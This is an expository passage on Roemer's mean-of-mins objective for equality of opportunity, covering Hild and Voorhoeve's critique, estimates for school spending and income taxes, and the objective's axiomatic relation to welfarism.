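Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, argue that Roemer "burdens the concept of equal opportunity with a foreign and controversial distributive principle". They define opportunities as equal when factors that ought not to matter, such as race, make no difference to people's outcomes. They think this ideal leaves open how much people should gain from factors that are allowed to matter, such as effort. Roemer answers that question in a utilitarian way by averaging over ranks.

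They illustrate the point with the average incomes of American workers in 1999, grouped by race (white, black and other) and five levels of education. They treat race as a circumstance and education as the only thing workers are responsible for. They assume that 20 cents of every dollar the government collects is lost in redistribution, and that transfers do not change how much education people get.

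If the government can base its transfers on both race and education, it can equalise opportunities in many ways. It could give every worker an income of $29,288, which would lower average income by $1,182. Or it could equalise incomes between the races within each level of education, so that all workers without a high-school degree earn $14,247 and all those with a bachelor's degree or more earn $52,802. This would lower average income by only $147. Race makes no difference to income in either case, so anyone who prefers one policy to the other must appeal to some further principle, such as merit or total income.

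Hild and Voorhoeve therefore propose a weaker test, which they call opportunity dominance. At each level of effort, the planner compares the worst-off people under two policies. If they are equally well off, she compares the second worst off, and so on. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good at every level of effort and better at one or more. The planner rejects every dominated policy and uses some other principle to choose among the rest.

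Of the four policies, the test eliminates 1 and 4, because at every rank the lowest outcome is higher under policy 3 than under either of them. It does not decide between policies 2 and 3, since policy 2 is better at the low rank and policy 3 at the other two. A planner with utilitarian sympathies would choose policy 3 for its higher average, and one who gave priority to the worst off would choose policy 2.

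### An extreme result

Hild and Voorhoeve also dispute Roemer's claim that his objective is a compromise. They calculated which transfers different planners would choose if the government could base transfers only on race, so that every worker of the same race paid or received the same sum.

| | No transfers | Maximin planner | Roemer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to each white worker | 0 | −$501 | −$1,940 |
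| Transfer to each black worker | 0 | $2,436 | $9,907 |
| Transfer to each other worker | 0 | $1,255 | $3,660 |
| Lowest income of any group | $11,948 | $14,384 | $12,945 |
| Average income | $30,469 | $30,385 | $30,143 |

A utilitarian planner would make no transfers, because every transfer wastes money. Roemer's objective leads to larger transfers than maximin does, and to a lower minimum income and a lower average income. This is a counterexample to the claim that the policy of Roemer's planner always lies between the utilitarian and maximin policies, at least when she measures effort by education.

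The result depends on the sizes of the types. White workers outnumber black workers by more than seven to one, so another dollar for each black worker costs each white worker less than 20 cents. Before any transfers, black graduates earn $11,847 less than white graduates, and Roemer's planner keeps raising the transfer until both have $52,268. But black workers without a high-school degree receive the same transfer of $9,907. They started $2,937 behind white workers with the same education and end up $8,910 ahead, so the racial gap at this level triples. The planner still counts this as an improvement, because the lowest income at this level rises from $11,948 to $12,945.

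One might try to prevent this by including group sizes in the objective. Hild and Voorhoeve tried weighting each of the lowest incomes by the number of people who earn it, and found that the score can then rise when the planner makes people poorer. The existing distribution scores $22,635 on this measure. Suppose the government takes $1,182 from every worker in the "other" category without a high-school degree and throws the money away. These workers replace black workers as the poorest group at that level of education, and because there are fewer of them, the lowest income at that level gets less weight. The score rises to $25,122, although nobody has gained.

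### Can the objective rise when nobody gains?

Hild and Voorhoeve's most serious objection is that Roemer's own formula can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a law caps everyone's income at the lowest that any race earns at their level of education. A planner who looks only at the lowest incomes is indifferent to the cap, since the mean of mins is $25,233 with or without it. Now suppose the cap leads all the white workers who would have stopped after high school to attend college without taking a degree. They earn $22,330, $1,492 less than they earned as high-school graduates before the cap. But more people are now at a level of education where the lowest income is higher, so the mean of mins rises by $664. Roemer's planner would therefore prefer the cap, although it makes many people worse off and nobody better off.

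A defender of Roemer can rightly reply that the objective rises here only because people move from one level of effort to another, which changes the weights in the average. Hild and Voorhoeve measured effort by level of education, whereas Roemer measures it by rank within a type, and every rank always contains the same share of people. If a planner uses the same income figures but ranks workers by income within each race, the mean of mins falls from about $23,300 before the cap to about $22,800 after it.

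The answer holds generally as long as people cannot change their type, because a policy that makes nobody worse off cannot then lower the outcome at any rank of any type, and so cannot lower the mean of mins. Hild and Voorhoeve's earlier working paper, *Roemer on Equality of Opportunity*, also accused Roemer of violating his own requirement that the chosen policy be Pareto efficient. This charge applies to a planner who uses ranks only in that she may be indifferent between two policies when one makes some people better off than the other does and nobody worse off. She can deal with such ties by comparing the second-lowest outcomes, as Hild and Voorhoeve do.

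This defence works only for someone who accepts ranks as the measure of effort. Hild and Voorhoeve do not, because measuring effort by rank holds no one responsible for average differences between types. Using ranks also does not prevent the very large transfers to small types, because small types are cheap to help however the planner measures effort. A defender can attribute those transfers to the limits on policy in the example. When the government may base transfers on education as well as race, Roemer's objective selects the policy that equalises incomes between the races at each level of education, at a cost of $147 per person.

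Roemer and Trannoy largely concede the point about the foreign principle. They say that equality of opportunity is not a complete theory of justice and does not specify how much to reward effort, so they would allow a planner to combine the lowest outcomes in ways other than averaging. In *On Several Approaches to Equality of Opportunity* (2012), Roemer proposes that a separate theory should limit how much inequality is acceptable.

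The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to bring in the further principle. Hild and Voorhoeve apply opportunity dominance first and leave open the choice among the policies that pass, while Roemer builds a principle into the objective so that the planner can rank every policy. If she measures effort by rank, the policy she chooses will also pass their test, except perhaps when there are ties. Under a policy that dominated it, the lowest outcome at each rank would be at least as high, so the average of these lowest outcomes could not be lower.

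Hild and Voorhoeve hope that their test will often leave little disagreement. In their example with transfers based only on race, a utilitarian choosing among the undominated policies selects the same transfers as a maximin planner, with each white worker paying $501. But this agreement depends on the figures. The same two planners would still disagree about policies 2 and 3, and a ministry that had to choose between those policies would need something like Roemer's average.

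## What policies does the objective recommend when it is applied to data?

To maximise the mean of mins, a planner has to predict how each type would fare under untried policies. Roemer and his co-authors have made such predictions for American school budgets and for income taxes in Europe and the United States.

### School spending in the United States

Betts and Roemer, in *Equalizing educational opportunity through educational finance reform*, asked how the United States should have divided its school budget to give young men equal opportunities to earn a good wage. They used the National Longitudinal Study of Young Men, a survey that recorded what each man's school district spent per pupil when he was 16, in the late 1960s, and what he earned at 30. Spending varied widely across districts, so they could estimate how the wage at each rank of each type rose with spending. They took the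 logarithm of the wage as the outcome, so the planner values a 10% raise equally whether a man earns a lot or a little.

American schools spent about $2,500 per pupil at the time, in 1989 dollars. In his 2002 paper, Roemer reported how the planner would divide that budget, and a larger one, among four types.

| Schooling of the better-educated parent | Spending per pupil, average $2,500 | Spending per pupil, average $4,330 |
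|---|---|---|
| 8 years or less | $5,360 | $7,310 |
| 9 to 11 years | $3,620 | $4,750 |
| 12 years | $1,880 | $3,610 |
| More than 12 years | $1,110 | $2,510 |
| Average wage, compared with equal spending | +2.6% | +2.3% |

Roemer's planner would spend almost five times as much on pupils of the most disadvantaged type as on those of the most advantaged, whereas many people think that equal opportunity means spending the same on every pupil. Average wages would also rise, because spending appears to help the children of less-educated parents slightly more, as Betts and Roemer explain in a later version of the study, *Equalizing Opportunity for Racial and Socioeconomic Groups in the United States*.

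The larger budget is the minimum the planner would need to equalise opportunities while spending at least $2,500 on each pupil. It is nearly three-quarters larger than the original, but American spending per pupil has more than doubled in real terms since the 1960s. Roemer concluded that the country could have afforded to phase in the policy without cutting any pupil's funding.

The differences between types are so large because school spending had only a small effect on wages in these data, where a 10% increase in spending raised later wages by little more than 1%. At that rate, raising a group's wages by a fifth takes between four and five times the spending. Roemer noted that economists did not fully understand why the effect was so small, and that a larger effect would make the recommended policy less lopsided. *Understanding the Effects of School Funding*, a research review from the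 Public Policy Institute of California, finds that several years of higher spending raise pupils' later wages and that the benefits tend to be greater for pupils from low-income families. This supports spending more on disadvantaged pupils, though perhaps not five times as much.

The exact figures are also not robust. Roemer had reported in 2000 that, with the same four types and the same budget, the planner would spend $4,770, $3,030, $2,220 and $530, so the largest amount was nine times the smallest. Even this spending would not have fully equalised opportunities, because wages at each rank would have been almost the same for three of the types but lower for the most disadvantaged type.

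Roemer called the calculation a normative experiment to show what equal opportunity would require if politics were no obstacle. He never expected a democracy to adopt a ratio of five or nine to one. Because voters rarely like programmes that benefit only some groups, in practice he favoured measures that apply to everyone but help the disadvantaged most, such as raising the school-leaving age. In developing countries, he suggested moving money from universities to primary schools. American school finance has since moved in the direction he wanted. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that state and federal money now goes disproportionately to districts serving low-income pupils, and that spending depends less on local property wealth than it used to.

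### Adding race to the circumstances

In the data, black men made up 38.1% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers, about three times their share of the population. Under the policy based on parents' education, they would still have made up 35.3%. Betts and Roemer therefore calculated a second policy, whose types also accounted for race. The table compares their 2000 and 2002 results, both for an average budget of $2,500.

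| Type | Spending per pupil, 2000 estimate | Spending per pupil, 2002 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Black, less-educated parents | $12,910 | $8,840 |
| Black, better-educated parents | $9,410 | $16,260 |
| White, less-educated parents | $2,530 | $2,610 |
| White, better-educated parents | $910 | $679 |

In both versions, black pupils with better-educated parents receive several times as much as white pupils with less-educated parents. In 2000, Roemer took this as a clear sign that being black was a much greater economic disadvantage than having poorly educated parents. By 2002 he thought that conclusion too hasty, because the black group was only about a quarter the size of the white one and so cost less to help.

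The order of the two black groups reversed between the versions. In 2000, Betts and Roemer counted parents as better educated if they had finished high school. In 2002, they drew the line at more than 10 years of schooling for black parents and more than 12 for white parents. Roemer explained that the black group with less-educated parents received less in 2002 because extra spending was estimated to raise their wages extremely little. So although the objective gives priority to the worst off at each rank, it can direct money away from people who are hard to help. The recommended $16,260 is more than six times the average spending of American schools, so the calculation assumes that the estimated effect of money holds far beyond the usual range of spending.

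Betts and Roemer also tried dividing pupils only into black and white. With a fixed budget, the planner would spend six to ten times as much on each black pupil as on each white one. If neither race could receive less than the national average, the ratio would be nine to one. Even the lower end of their margin of error implied a large shift of money between the races.

Unlike the policy based on parents' education, these policies would reduce average wages, by about 2% with the four types and about 5% with two.

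Roemer and Betts applied their results to the American debate about affirmative action, in which many institutions were replacing race with family income or education as the basis for preference. They argued that a policy based only on social background would barely change the position of black workers, and that taking race into account directly was probably necessary. Roemer added that the results only suggest this, since an institution might find other characteristics that identify nearly the same people. He uses the debate in his 2023–24 paper to show why his vocabulary is useful. People who want universities to choose students by merit alone reject equality of opportunity as he defines it, whereas people who want to replace race with social background accept it but disagree about which circumstances to count.

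### Taxes and transfers

A government can also equalise opportunities by taxing incomes after people start earning. Roemer, Aaberge and colleagues (2003), in *To what extent do fiscal regimes equalize opportunities for income acquisition*, studied how well existing taxes do this. They divided young men in each country into three types by whether their parents had only elementary education, had finished secondary school or had some higher education.

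They found that a simple formula described almost every country's system well. A man who earns x before tax has (1 − a)x + c afterwards, where a is the tax rate and c is a transfer that everyone receives. They then looked for the values of a and c that maximise the mean of mins while leaving the government the same revenue for its other spending. Before tax, the men with the least-educated parents had the lowest incomes at every rank, so their curve was the lower envelope. Maximising the mean of mins therefore meant maximising that type's average after-tax income, as it would under Van de gaer's objective.

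A higher tax rate moves money towards this type but leads everyone to work less. The researchers assumed that a 10% cut in take-home wages would reduce working hours by about 0.6%. Let M be the average income of the whole population without any redistributive tax, and m the average income of the worst-off type. On these assumptions, the worst-off type's average income after tax is

(1 − a)^0.06 × [m + a(M − m)],

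minus a fixed amount for the government's other spending. The first factor captures the fall in earnings, and the term a(M − m) is the money that the tax moves towards the type. If M is 30,000 and m is 24,000, the best tax rate is about 72%. If m is 29,000, the best rate is zero, because the type loses more in earnings than it gains in transfers. Redistribution is worthwhile only if M exceeds m by more than about 6%.

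The 2002 paper reports the following results. Its index is close to 1 when the existing system does almost as well as the best one.

| Country | Existing tax rate | Best rate for the objective | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 53.1% | 53.5% | 0.9996 |
| Spain | 37.6% | 60.5% | 0.748 |
| Britain | 36.4% | 70.9% | 0.615 |
| United States | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.200 |
| Italy | 23.2% | 81.9% | 0.160 |
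| Netherlands | 53.3% | 47.4% | taxes too much |
| Germany | 36.4% | 0 | taxes too much |
| Denmark | 44.0% | 0 | taxes too much |
| Norway | 39.3% | 0 | taxes too much |
| Sweden | 52.4% | 0 | taxes too much |

That paper's abstract refers to eleven countries, but its table omits France. An earlier working paper by Roemer and colleagues covered only ten countries and had no French contributor. By the time the article appeared in 2003, two economists from the University of Cergy-Pontoise had joined the team.

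Britain and Germany had the same tax rate, but by this standard Britain taxed far too little and Germany too much, because their incomes before tax were distributed differently. In Germany and the Nordic countries, young men with poorly educated parents earned nearly as much as everyone else, so a redistributive tax had little to correct and its effect on work outweighed the benefit. Roemer suggested that Denmark and Sweden may have had such small gaps because of their relatively homogeneous populations, good schools and, perhaps most important, a "solidaristic" wage policy that had narrowed differences in pay.

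Roemer offered three possible explanations for the high taxes. The northern countries may want more equal incomes, not just equal opportunities. They may be pursuing equal opportunities but counting more circumstances than parents' education. Or the researchers may have considered too narrow a range of policies, since every type had to face the same tax. Roemer thought that with more flexible policies, probably no country would turn out to have fully equalised opportunities.

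To test the effect of a longer list of circumstances, the researchers added IQ for the four countries where they could find test scores from the early teenage years. They split each type into men with above-average and below-average IQ, which made six types. The best tax rate rose from 47% to 70% in the Netherlands, so the country was no longer taxing too much. In Sweden it rose from 0 to 25.7%, but the actual rate was still too high. In Denmark it stayed at zero. In the United States it rose from 64.7% to 72.3%, and the index fell to 0.165. Roemer added that a finer division by IQ might have changed the conclusion about Denmark too.

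The results also depend heavily on how people respond to taxes. In an earlier study of the United States, where the existing rate was 21%, Roemer and the economist Marianne Page found that the best rate was 26.5% if the response was twice as strong as the later study assumed, and 76.5% if it was half as strong. Economists disagree about the size of this response, so the objective alone does not determine whether the United States should raise its rate slightly or to Nordic levels. Aaberge, Colombino and Roemer (2001), in *Equality of Opportunity versus Equality of Outcome in Analysing Optimal Income Taxation*, used Italian data to study a more general objective, in which the planner can also vary the weight on income differences between types and within them.

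### Measuring development by opportunity

Economists usually measure a country's development by its gross domestic product (GDP) per head, the value of what it produces divided by its population. Roemer (2013), in *Economic Development As Opportunity Equalization*, argues that this measure is not neutral, because it treats income as welfare and judges a society by the average, as a utilitarian would. He also rejects a possible defence of GDP per head as a measure of technological progress only, arguing that nobody would call a society highly developed if slaves ran its advanced technology and a prince took nearly everything they produced.

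He proposes two numbers instead. The first, the level of development, is the mean of mins for income after taxes and transfers, which in most countries is close to the average income of the most disadvantaged type. The second, the degree of opportunity equality, is the share of income inequality that circumstances do not explain. He measures inequality as the variance of incomes divided by the square of their average. He then replaces each person's income with the average for their type, so that only inequality between types remains, and divides that inequality by the actual total. The degree is one minus this ratio.

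Roemer calculated both numbers for male workers in 22 European countries in 2005, using three types based on parents' education. One country counts as more developed than another only if it does better on both. Denmark, Iceland, Germany, Britain and the Netherlands were the only countries for which no other country did better on both. Hungary, Poland and most other eastern European countries had the lowest levels.

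The school budget based on race and parents' education would lower average wages by 2%, so a finance ministry that aims to raise GDP would count it as a loss. A ministry that used Roemer's measures would count the gain to the disadvantaged types as development, without having to show that investing in them increased total output.

The second number is much less reliable than the first. In Austria, parents' education accounted for only about 3% of income inequality. For Brazil, Roemer used race, urban or rural background and the sex of the head of the childhood household, which together explained just 1.6% and would make opportunities there look more equal than in Austria. The economists Francisco Ferreira and Jérémie Gignoux had attributed about 32% of Brazilian inequality to a set of circumstances that included parents' education. Sweden's figure was 1.5% in the European comparison, although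 Björklund, Jäntti and Roemer had put it at 25% or more using over a thousand types. Roemer regards the second number as an upper limit on the contribution of effort, but these limits can't be used to rank countries because the data behind them differ so much.

### Doubts about practical use

Ravi Kanbur, an economist at Cornell University, and Adam Wagstaff of the World Bank think this problem is serious enough to make such estimates misleading. *How Useful is Inequality of Opportunity as a Policy Construct?* (Kanbur and Wagstaff, 2014) discusses a 2009 World Bank study that attributed between a quarter (in Colombia) and half (in Guatemala) of income inequality to circumstances. The study described these figures as lower limits, but Kanbur and Wagstaff expect officials to treat them as the true values. A minister who hears "25%" may decide that opportunities are fairly equal and turn to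 other priorities, even though the true figure could be 75%. A country's estimate could also fall over time while the true value stayed the same.

Kanbur and Wagstaff also object that the World Bank study treated inequality due to luck and talent as fair, although nobody chooses their inborn talent. For children, the study measured only the inequality in access to services, such as schooling and clean water, that family background and similar circumstances could predict. Yet it also stated that small children are not responsible for their access to anything, which implies that all inequality in their access is unfair. On talent and on children, Roemer's own view is close to theirs, so these objections apply more to how other economists have used the idea than to his theory.

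A deeper objection does apply to Roemer. Kanbur and Wagstaff imagine people who start out equal and freely enter a lottery that leaves some of them destitute. Although opportunities were equal, Kanbur and Wagstaff think it would be repugnant for someone serving soup to the hungry to ask whether each person was there because of circumstances or a lack of effort. The winners' children will also have better schools than the losers' children, so a government that wants to equalize the children's opportunities has to take away winnings that it regards as fair.

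Roemer answers sceptics that even a short list of circumstances can justify action. This works well for school spending, where the recommended policy goes well beyond what governments do, but it is less convincing for taxes. With parents' education as the only circumstance, Roemer's planner would abolish redistributive income tax in Germany and the three Nordic countries. In the Netherlands, the planner would cut the tax rate on the same basis but raise it once IQ is added. Roemer is right that missing circumstances make the planner compensate too little, but in a country that already redistributes a lot, this means the planner will recommend dismantling policies that a longer list might justify.

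A tax rate of zero also makes the soup line a practical problem, because every citizen would owe the same lump sum regardless of income. François Bourguignon, Ferreira and Michael Walton deal with this by requiring a government to prevent severe deprivation while it pursues equal opportunities. Ferreira and Brunori (2025), in *Inherited Inequality, Meritocracy, and the Purpose of Economic Growth*, also want to make room for the eradication of poverty, along with equal liberties and fair processes. They propose replacing the static objectives of the 1990s with a dynamic one that can be used to evaluate economic growth, and they illustrate their discussion with British survey data from 2009 to 2019.

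## Is Roemer's objective a social welfare function in the usual sense?

Roemer's objective ranks social states, as the usual social welfare functions do, but they are welfarist and it is not. The mean of mins gives every state a number, so it can rank any two states, whereas Hild and Voorhoeve's opportunity dominance cannot rank some pairs, such as policies 2 and 3. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name "social welfare function" for a rule that starts from a separate income distribution for each type.

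### Two societies with the same outcomes

Two hypothetical societies, Level and Tilted, each have three members of type A and three of type B. Within each type, one member has a low rank, one a middle rank and one a high rank.

| Society | Type A | Type B | Average | Lowest | Mean of mins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Tilted | 2, 2, 4 | 4, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |

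In both societies two people have 2, two have 4 and two have 6. A planner who sees only these six numbers has to judge the societies equally good, however much she dislikes inequality. Roemer's planner prefers Level, where a person's type makes no difference to the outcome. Wienand and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two societies have the same income distribution, but circumstances entirely determine people's income prospects in one and have no influence on them in the other.

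Roemer (2002) points out that a utilitarian or maximin planner can find her best policy if she knows the set of outcomes each policy would produce, while his planner must also know how the outcomes are distributed within each type. In *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021) explain that a welfarist needs a list of how well off people are, while an egalitarian about opportunity needs a matrix with a row for each type and a column for each level of effort. If the planner accepts Roemer's assumptions about effort, she can fill in the columns by ranking the members of each type, so the only extra information she needs is each person's type. This is hard to get in practice, because tax records show what people earn but rarely their parents' education.

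Roemer thinks the extra information reflects a common opinion that how much society should help people depends on how hard they tried as well as how badly off they are. Since his outcomes need not be welfare, he notes that "consequentialist" would describe the two rival planners more accurately than "welfarist", and he calls his own approach non-consequentialist. That label is open to dispute, because his planner still judges a policy entirely by its results, and someone who counts the gap between types as one of those results could call her a consequentialist too.

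### The standard axioms

Economists often classify social welfare functions by the axioms, or basic principles, that they satisfy. Brunori and colleagues list five that lead to prioritarian functions: anonymity, strong Pareto, the transfer principle, separability and continuity. The table adds weak Pareto and uses a mild form of the transfer principle, because the usual form requires a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one to be an improvement, which excludes utilitarian functions.

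| Axiom | Utilitarian average | Maximin | Mean of mins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity: if people exchange outcomes, the state is as good as before | Yes | Yes | Only within limits |
| Weak Pareto: if everyone gains, the state is better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto: if someone gains and nobody loses, the state is better | Yes | No | No |
| Transfers: moving some of the outcome from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, never makes the state worse | Yes | Yes | No |
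| Separability: people whose outcomes are the same in two states do not affect how those states rank | Yes | No | No |
| Continuity: very small changes in outcomes cannot cause a jump in the ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Roemer's planner is indifferent if two members of the same type exchange outcomes. She is also indifferent if two whole types exchange their distributions, because the formula does not depend on which type is lowest. Wienand and colleagues adopt this limited form of anonymity, under which only the types are interchangeable. They admit that it excludes a plausible egalitarian view. Someone who cares about family dynasties might welcome a reversal in which the children of the poor became rich and the children of the rich became poor, but a planner with this axiom would think it no better than the rich staying rich.

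Exchanging outcomes between individuals of different types can change the mean of mins. Two such exchanges turn Level into Tilted. If the member of A who has 4 exchanges outcomes with the member of B who has 2, the mean of mins falls from 4 to 3.33. If the member of A who has 6 then exchanges outcomes with a member of B who has 4, it falls to 2.67.

Roemer assumes anonymity when he calls his objective non-welfarist, since he describes the welfarist's information as a set of numbers with no names attached. If nobody ever changes type, a planner could write the mean of mins as a function of outcomes alone, provided each outcome is labelled with a person's name, such as Anne or Paul. But she could not explain why the function treats Anne and Paul differently without mentioning their circumstances.

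Weak Pareto holds because a gain for everyone raises each type's outcome at every rank, and therefore the lowest outcome at each rank. Strong Pareto fails because gains above that lowest outcome do not affect the objective. If the best-off member of B in Level received 10 instead of 6 and no one else's outcome changed, the mean of mins would still be 4, so Roemer's planner would be indifferent to the gain. If she broke such ties as Hild and Voorhoeve do, no real-valued function could represent her whole ranking. Maximin also violates strong Pareto, so this failure does not distinguish Roemer from the welfarists.

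Roemer's objective violates the transfer principle. Suppose type A has outcomes (2, 6) at low and high effort and type B has (5, 9), so the mean of the minimums at each effort level is 4. The planner now considers transfers of 0.5 from a richer person to a poorer one.

| From | To | Mean of mins afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B's 9 | A's 6 | 4.25 |
| A's 6 | A's 2 | 4 |
| A's 6 | B's 5 | 3.75 |

The gift from B's 9 to A's 6 narrows a gap between people who made the same effort, so the objective rises. The gift within type A leaves the objective unchanged, because the loss at the high rank cancels the gain at the low rank. The gift from A's 6 to B's 5 reduces inequality by any ordinary measure, but it takes from a disadvantaged person who worked hard and gives to an advantaged person who did not. The objective falls, because the giver has the lowest outcome at the high rank, while the recipient's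 gain doesn't count because A's 2 is the lowest outcome at the low rank.

Many people will agree with her, but they may hesitate if B's member at the low rank has only 2.1. The same transfer would still lower the mean of mins from 4 to 3.75, but the recipient would be almost the poorest person in the society, and a welfarist who cares about poverty would make the transfer without asking how he came to be poor. Brunori and colleagues find that anonymity and the transfer principle are the main sources of conflict between equality of opportunity and prioritarianism, and that the conflict disappears if a planner applies the two axioms only within suitable groups.

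Roemer's objective violates the separability axiom, which requires that a choice affecting only one type not depend on the outcomes of the others. Suppose the planner must choose between (2, 6, 7) and (3, 4, 7) for type A, and her choice doesn't affect type B. If B has (7, 8, 9), the mean of mins is 5 with (2, 6, 7) and 4.67 with (3, 4, 7), so she chooses (2, 6, 7). If B has (3, 4, 9), the means are 4.33 and 4.67, so she chooses (3, 4, 7). Her choice depends on B's outcomes because, at each effort level, she doesn't count gains to A beyond what B has.

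### What kind of number the outcome must be

A maximin planner only needs to know who is worse off than whom, so she can replace every outcome by its logarithm without changing any decision. A utilitarian planner has to compare gains and losses but not levels, so adding 100 to Paul's score in every state would not change her decisions. Roemer's planner compares levels between types to find the lowest outcome at each rank, and she compares gains when she averages over ranks. She therefore needs a single scale for everyone, which she can change only by multiplying all outcomes by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them.

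For example, suppose the lowest incomes at two ranks are 10 and 40 under one policy, and 22 and 24 under another. The averages are 25 and 23, so the planner chooses the first policy. If she measures the outcome by the logarithm of income, the averages are 3.00 and 3.13, and she chooses the second. Betts and Roemer used the logarithm of wages in their work on schools, while the study of income taxes used income itself. The logarithm therefore made the planner in the schools study averse to inequality between ranks, which the mean-of-mins formula does not do by itself.

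Economists express these requirements as invariance axioms, which list the changes of scale that must leave a ranking unchanged. *Equality of opportunity versus equality of opportunity sets*, by Ooghe, Schokkaert and Van de gaer, characterises both Roemer's rule and Van de gaer's, and shows that different invariance axioms allow a planner to do more than add up outcomes. This is relevant to income and years of life, which have a natural zero. The ranking of health policies should not depend on whether the ministry counts in years or months, but it need not stay the same if ten years are added to everyone's life.

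The planner also doesn't have to compare one person's utility with another's when the outcome is income or years of life. But when the outcome is income, even weak Pareto implies little about welfare. Everyone's income might rise because everyone worked longer hours, and they might all regret it.

The tax study shows how much this can matter. As Roemer explains, he and his colleagues predicted how men would respond to taxes by assuming that each cared about his after-tax income minus a cost of working. Their planner, however, maximised after-tax income alone. She counted the pay that a man lost by working less and ignored the leisure he gained. If she had maximised utility instead, the worst-off type would have had an average of

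(1 − a)^0.06 × [(1 − a)m / 1.06 + aM],

minus the same fixed amount for the government's other spending. As before, a is the tax rate, M the average income of the whole population without the tax, and m that of the worst-off type. Dividing by 1.06 removes the cost of working, which under the study's assumptions is about 6% of take-home pay. This expression is at its highest when

a / (1 − a) = (M − m) / (0.06M).

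Using utility instead of income as the outcome raises the best tax rate only from 72% to 77% if M is 30,000 and m is 24,000, but from zero to about 36% if m is 29,000. With utility, the best rate is above zero whenever the worst-off type earns less than the average. So the study's finding that Germany and the three Nordic countries should have no redistributive income tax depends on its use of income as the outcome. Under utility, those countries might still tax above the best rate, but that rate would not be zero.

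### One ministry at a time

A planner who equalises opportunities for one good leaves other goods to other planners. A health ministry may try to equalise opportunities for a long life while an education ministry does the same for exam results. Calsamiglia (2009), in *Decentralizing Equality of Opportunity*, calls these local justice problems. The global problem is to make people's overall well-being independent of characteristics that should not affect it, and solving each local problem does not necessarily solve the global one.

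An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Anna and Ben each have ten hours a week to divide between school and music, and they care only about their total points. An hour of music is worth 1.5 points to either of them. An hour of study is worth 2 to Ben but only 1 to Anna, whose parents cannot help her. Ben studies all week and gets 20, while Anna plays music and gets 15. The education ministry now gives Anna 20 points at school, whatever she does there, so that her result matches Ben's. She still plays music all week, so she has 35 points to Ben's 20. Equalising school results has reversed the overall inequality and widened it from 5 points to 15.

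If the ministry had given Anna extra teaching that made an hour of study worth 2 to her as well, both would have studied and both would have had 20. Calsamiglia proves that controlling for effort in each sector is enough for equal opportunity overall, although the global ideal does not itself require it. Under some conditions, each sector must make the rewards to effort equal. She concludes that most affirmative action policies may not contribute to equality of opportunity.

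Measuring effort by rank would not reveal the ministry's mistake. If all children with Anna's background respond as she does, she and Ben are each in the middle of their own type, and they have the same school result. A ministry that maximised the mean of mins for exam results would therefore see no gap between them to correct.

### Can a welfarist reach the same judgements?

Some economists deny that equality of opportunity and welfarism are different. Maniquet (2004), in *On the equivalence between welfarism and equality of opportunity*, defines a welfarist as someone who gives each individual an index of well-being, comparable between people, and combines the indices by a single rule. An egalitarian about opportunity separates the characteristics people control from those they do not, and reduces inequalities due to the latter. Maniquet proves that the two make equivalent judgements about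 the allocation of resources, provided that individuals who are indifferent between two allocations have no influence on how society ranks those allocations.

A planner can build responsibility into the index. Suppose Cohen's wasteful shopper and dialysis patient each have 30,000 a year, dialysis costs 10,000, and the two are equally satisfied with their lives. The planner could compare how much money each would need, with healthy kidneys, to be as satisfied as he is now, rather than compare their satisfaction. The shopper already has healthy kidneys, so his index is 30,000. The patient would be just as satisfied with 20,000 and no disease, so his index is 20,000. If the planner raises the lowest index, she helps the patient and not the shopper. She uses only the indices, yet she compensates for illness and holds people responsible for their tastes.

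Maniquet's condition resembles separability, and Roemer's objective does not meet it. In the example where B's outcomes determined a choice that affected only A, the members of B would have been indifferent between the two options. The theorem therefore does not show that the mean of mins is actually welfarist, though it may apply to other ways of pursuing equal opportunity.

No sum of individual indices, each depending only on a person's own outcome, type and rank, can reproduce Roemer's full ranking. If types A and B both have 6 at the high rank, raising B to 10 doesn't change the mean of mins, so B's index must be the same at 10 as at 6. The same argument works for any two numbers, for either type and at any rank, so everyone's index would have to be constant, and the planner would be indifferent between all states.

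Using the lowest index instead of the sum cannot reproduce the ranking given by the mean of mins either. Starting from Level, the mean of mins rises if both people at the low rank gain, and also if both people at the high rank gain. The lowest index rises in the first case only if everyone who has it is at the low rank, and in the second only if everyone who has it is at the high rank. These conditions cannot both hold at Level.

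But a planner who has to choose one policy does not need the full ranking. Carroll (2025), in *Is Equal Opportunity Different from Welfarism?*, asks whether a welfarist could have chosen the same allocations as an egalitarian about opportunity. For a standard class of resource allocation problems, the answer is typically no. But Carroll also identifies a rich class of cases in which a suitable welfarist criterion exists. In those cases the planner can add up individual welfares or take the lowest, and other ways of combining them would not cover any more cases. Part of the reason is that the planner can choose how to measure welfare, so adding up the square roots of people's welfare, for example, is the same as adding up welfare on a different scale.

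Neither result contradicts Roemer, because he uses "welfare" differently. He fixes the outcome in advance and shows that a list of those outcomes is not enough to rank policies. Maniquet and Carroll let the theorist choose the index, so the judgement about responsibility that Roemer puts into the types can go into the index instead. The planner still needs to know who has kidney disease or whose parents left school early.

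In the tax study, Roemer's planner in effect maximised the average income of the men with the least-educated parents. A welfarist would choose the same tax rate if she maximised the sum of an index equal to income for these men and constant for everyone else. But few people would call this index a measure of welfare, because it has the same value for a graduate's son whether his income is 10,000 or 100,000 a year.

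## Which rankings of policies compensate people for their circumstances?

Hild and Voorhoeve objected that Roemer, by averaging over ranks, had built a disputed principle about the rewards of effort into his objective. In his 2012 paper, Roemer separated that principle from compensation for circumstances. He argued that a planner committed to such compensation, whatever she thinks about effort, must rank policies only by the lower envelope L(p, φ), the lowest outcome of any type at each rank. Averaging is one of many ways to turn that envelope into a number.

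### A general objective

Let Γ (the Greek letter gamma) be any rule that takes a whole envelope and returns one number. Mathematicians call such a rule a functional, because its input is a whole function. Γ is increasing if the number goes up whenever the envelope rises at some ranks and falls at none. Among the policies she can afford, the planner chooses the φ that maximises

Γ(L(·, φ)),

where the dot means that Γ uses the lowest outcomes at all ranks together. If Γ takes their average, this is the mean of mins. If it counts low ranks more heavily than high ones, it is a different objective with the same envelope inside it.
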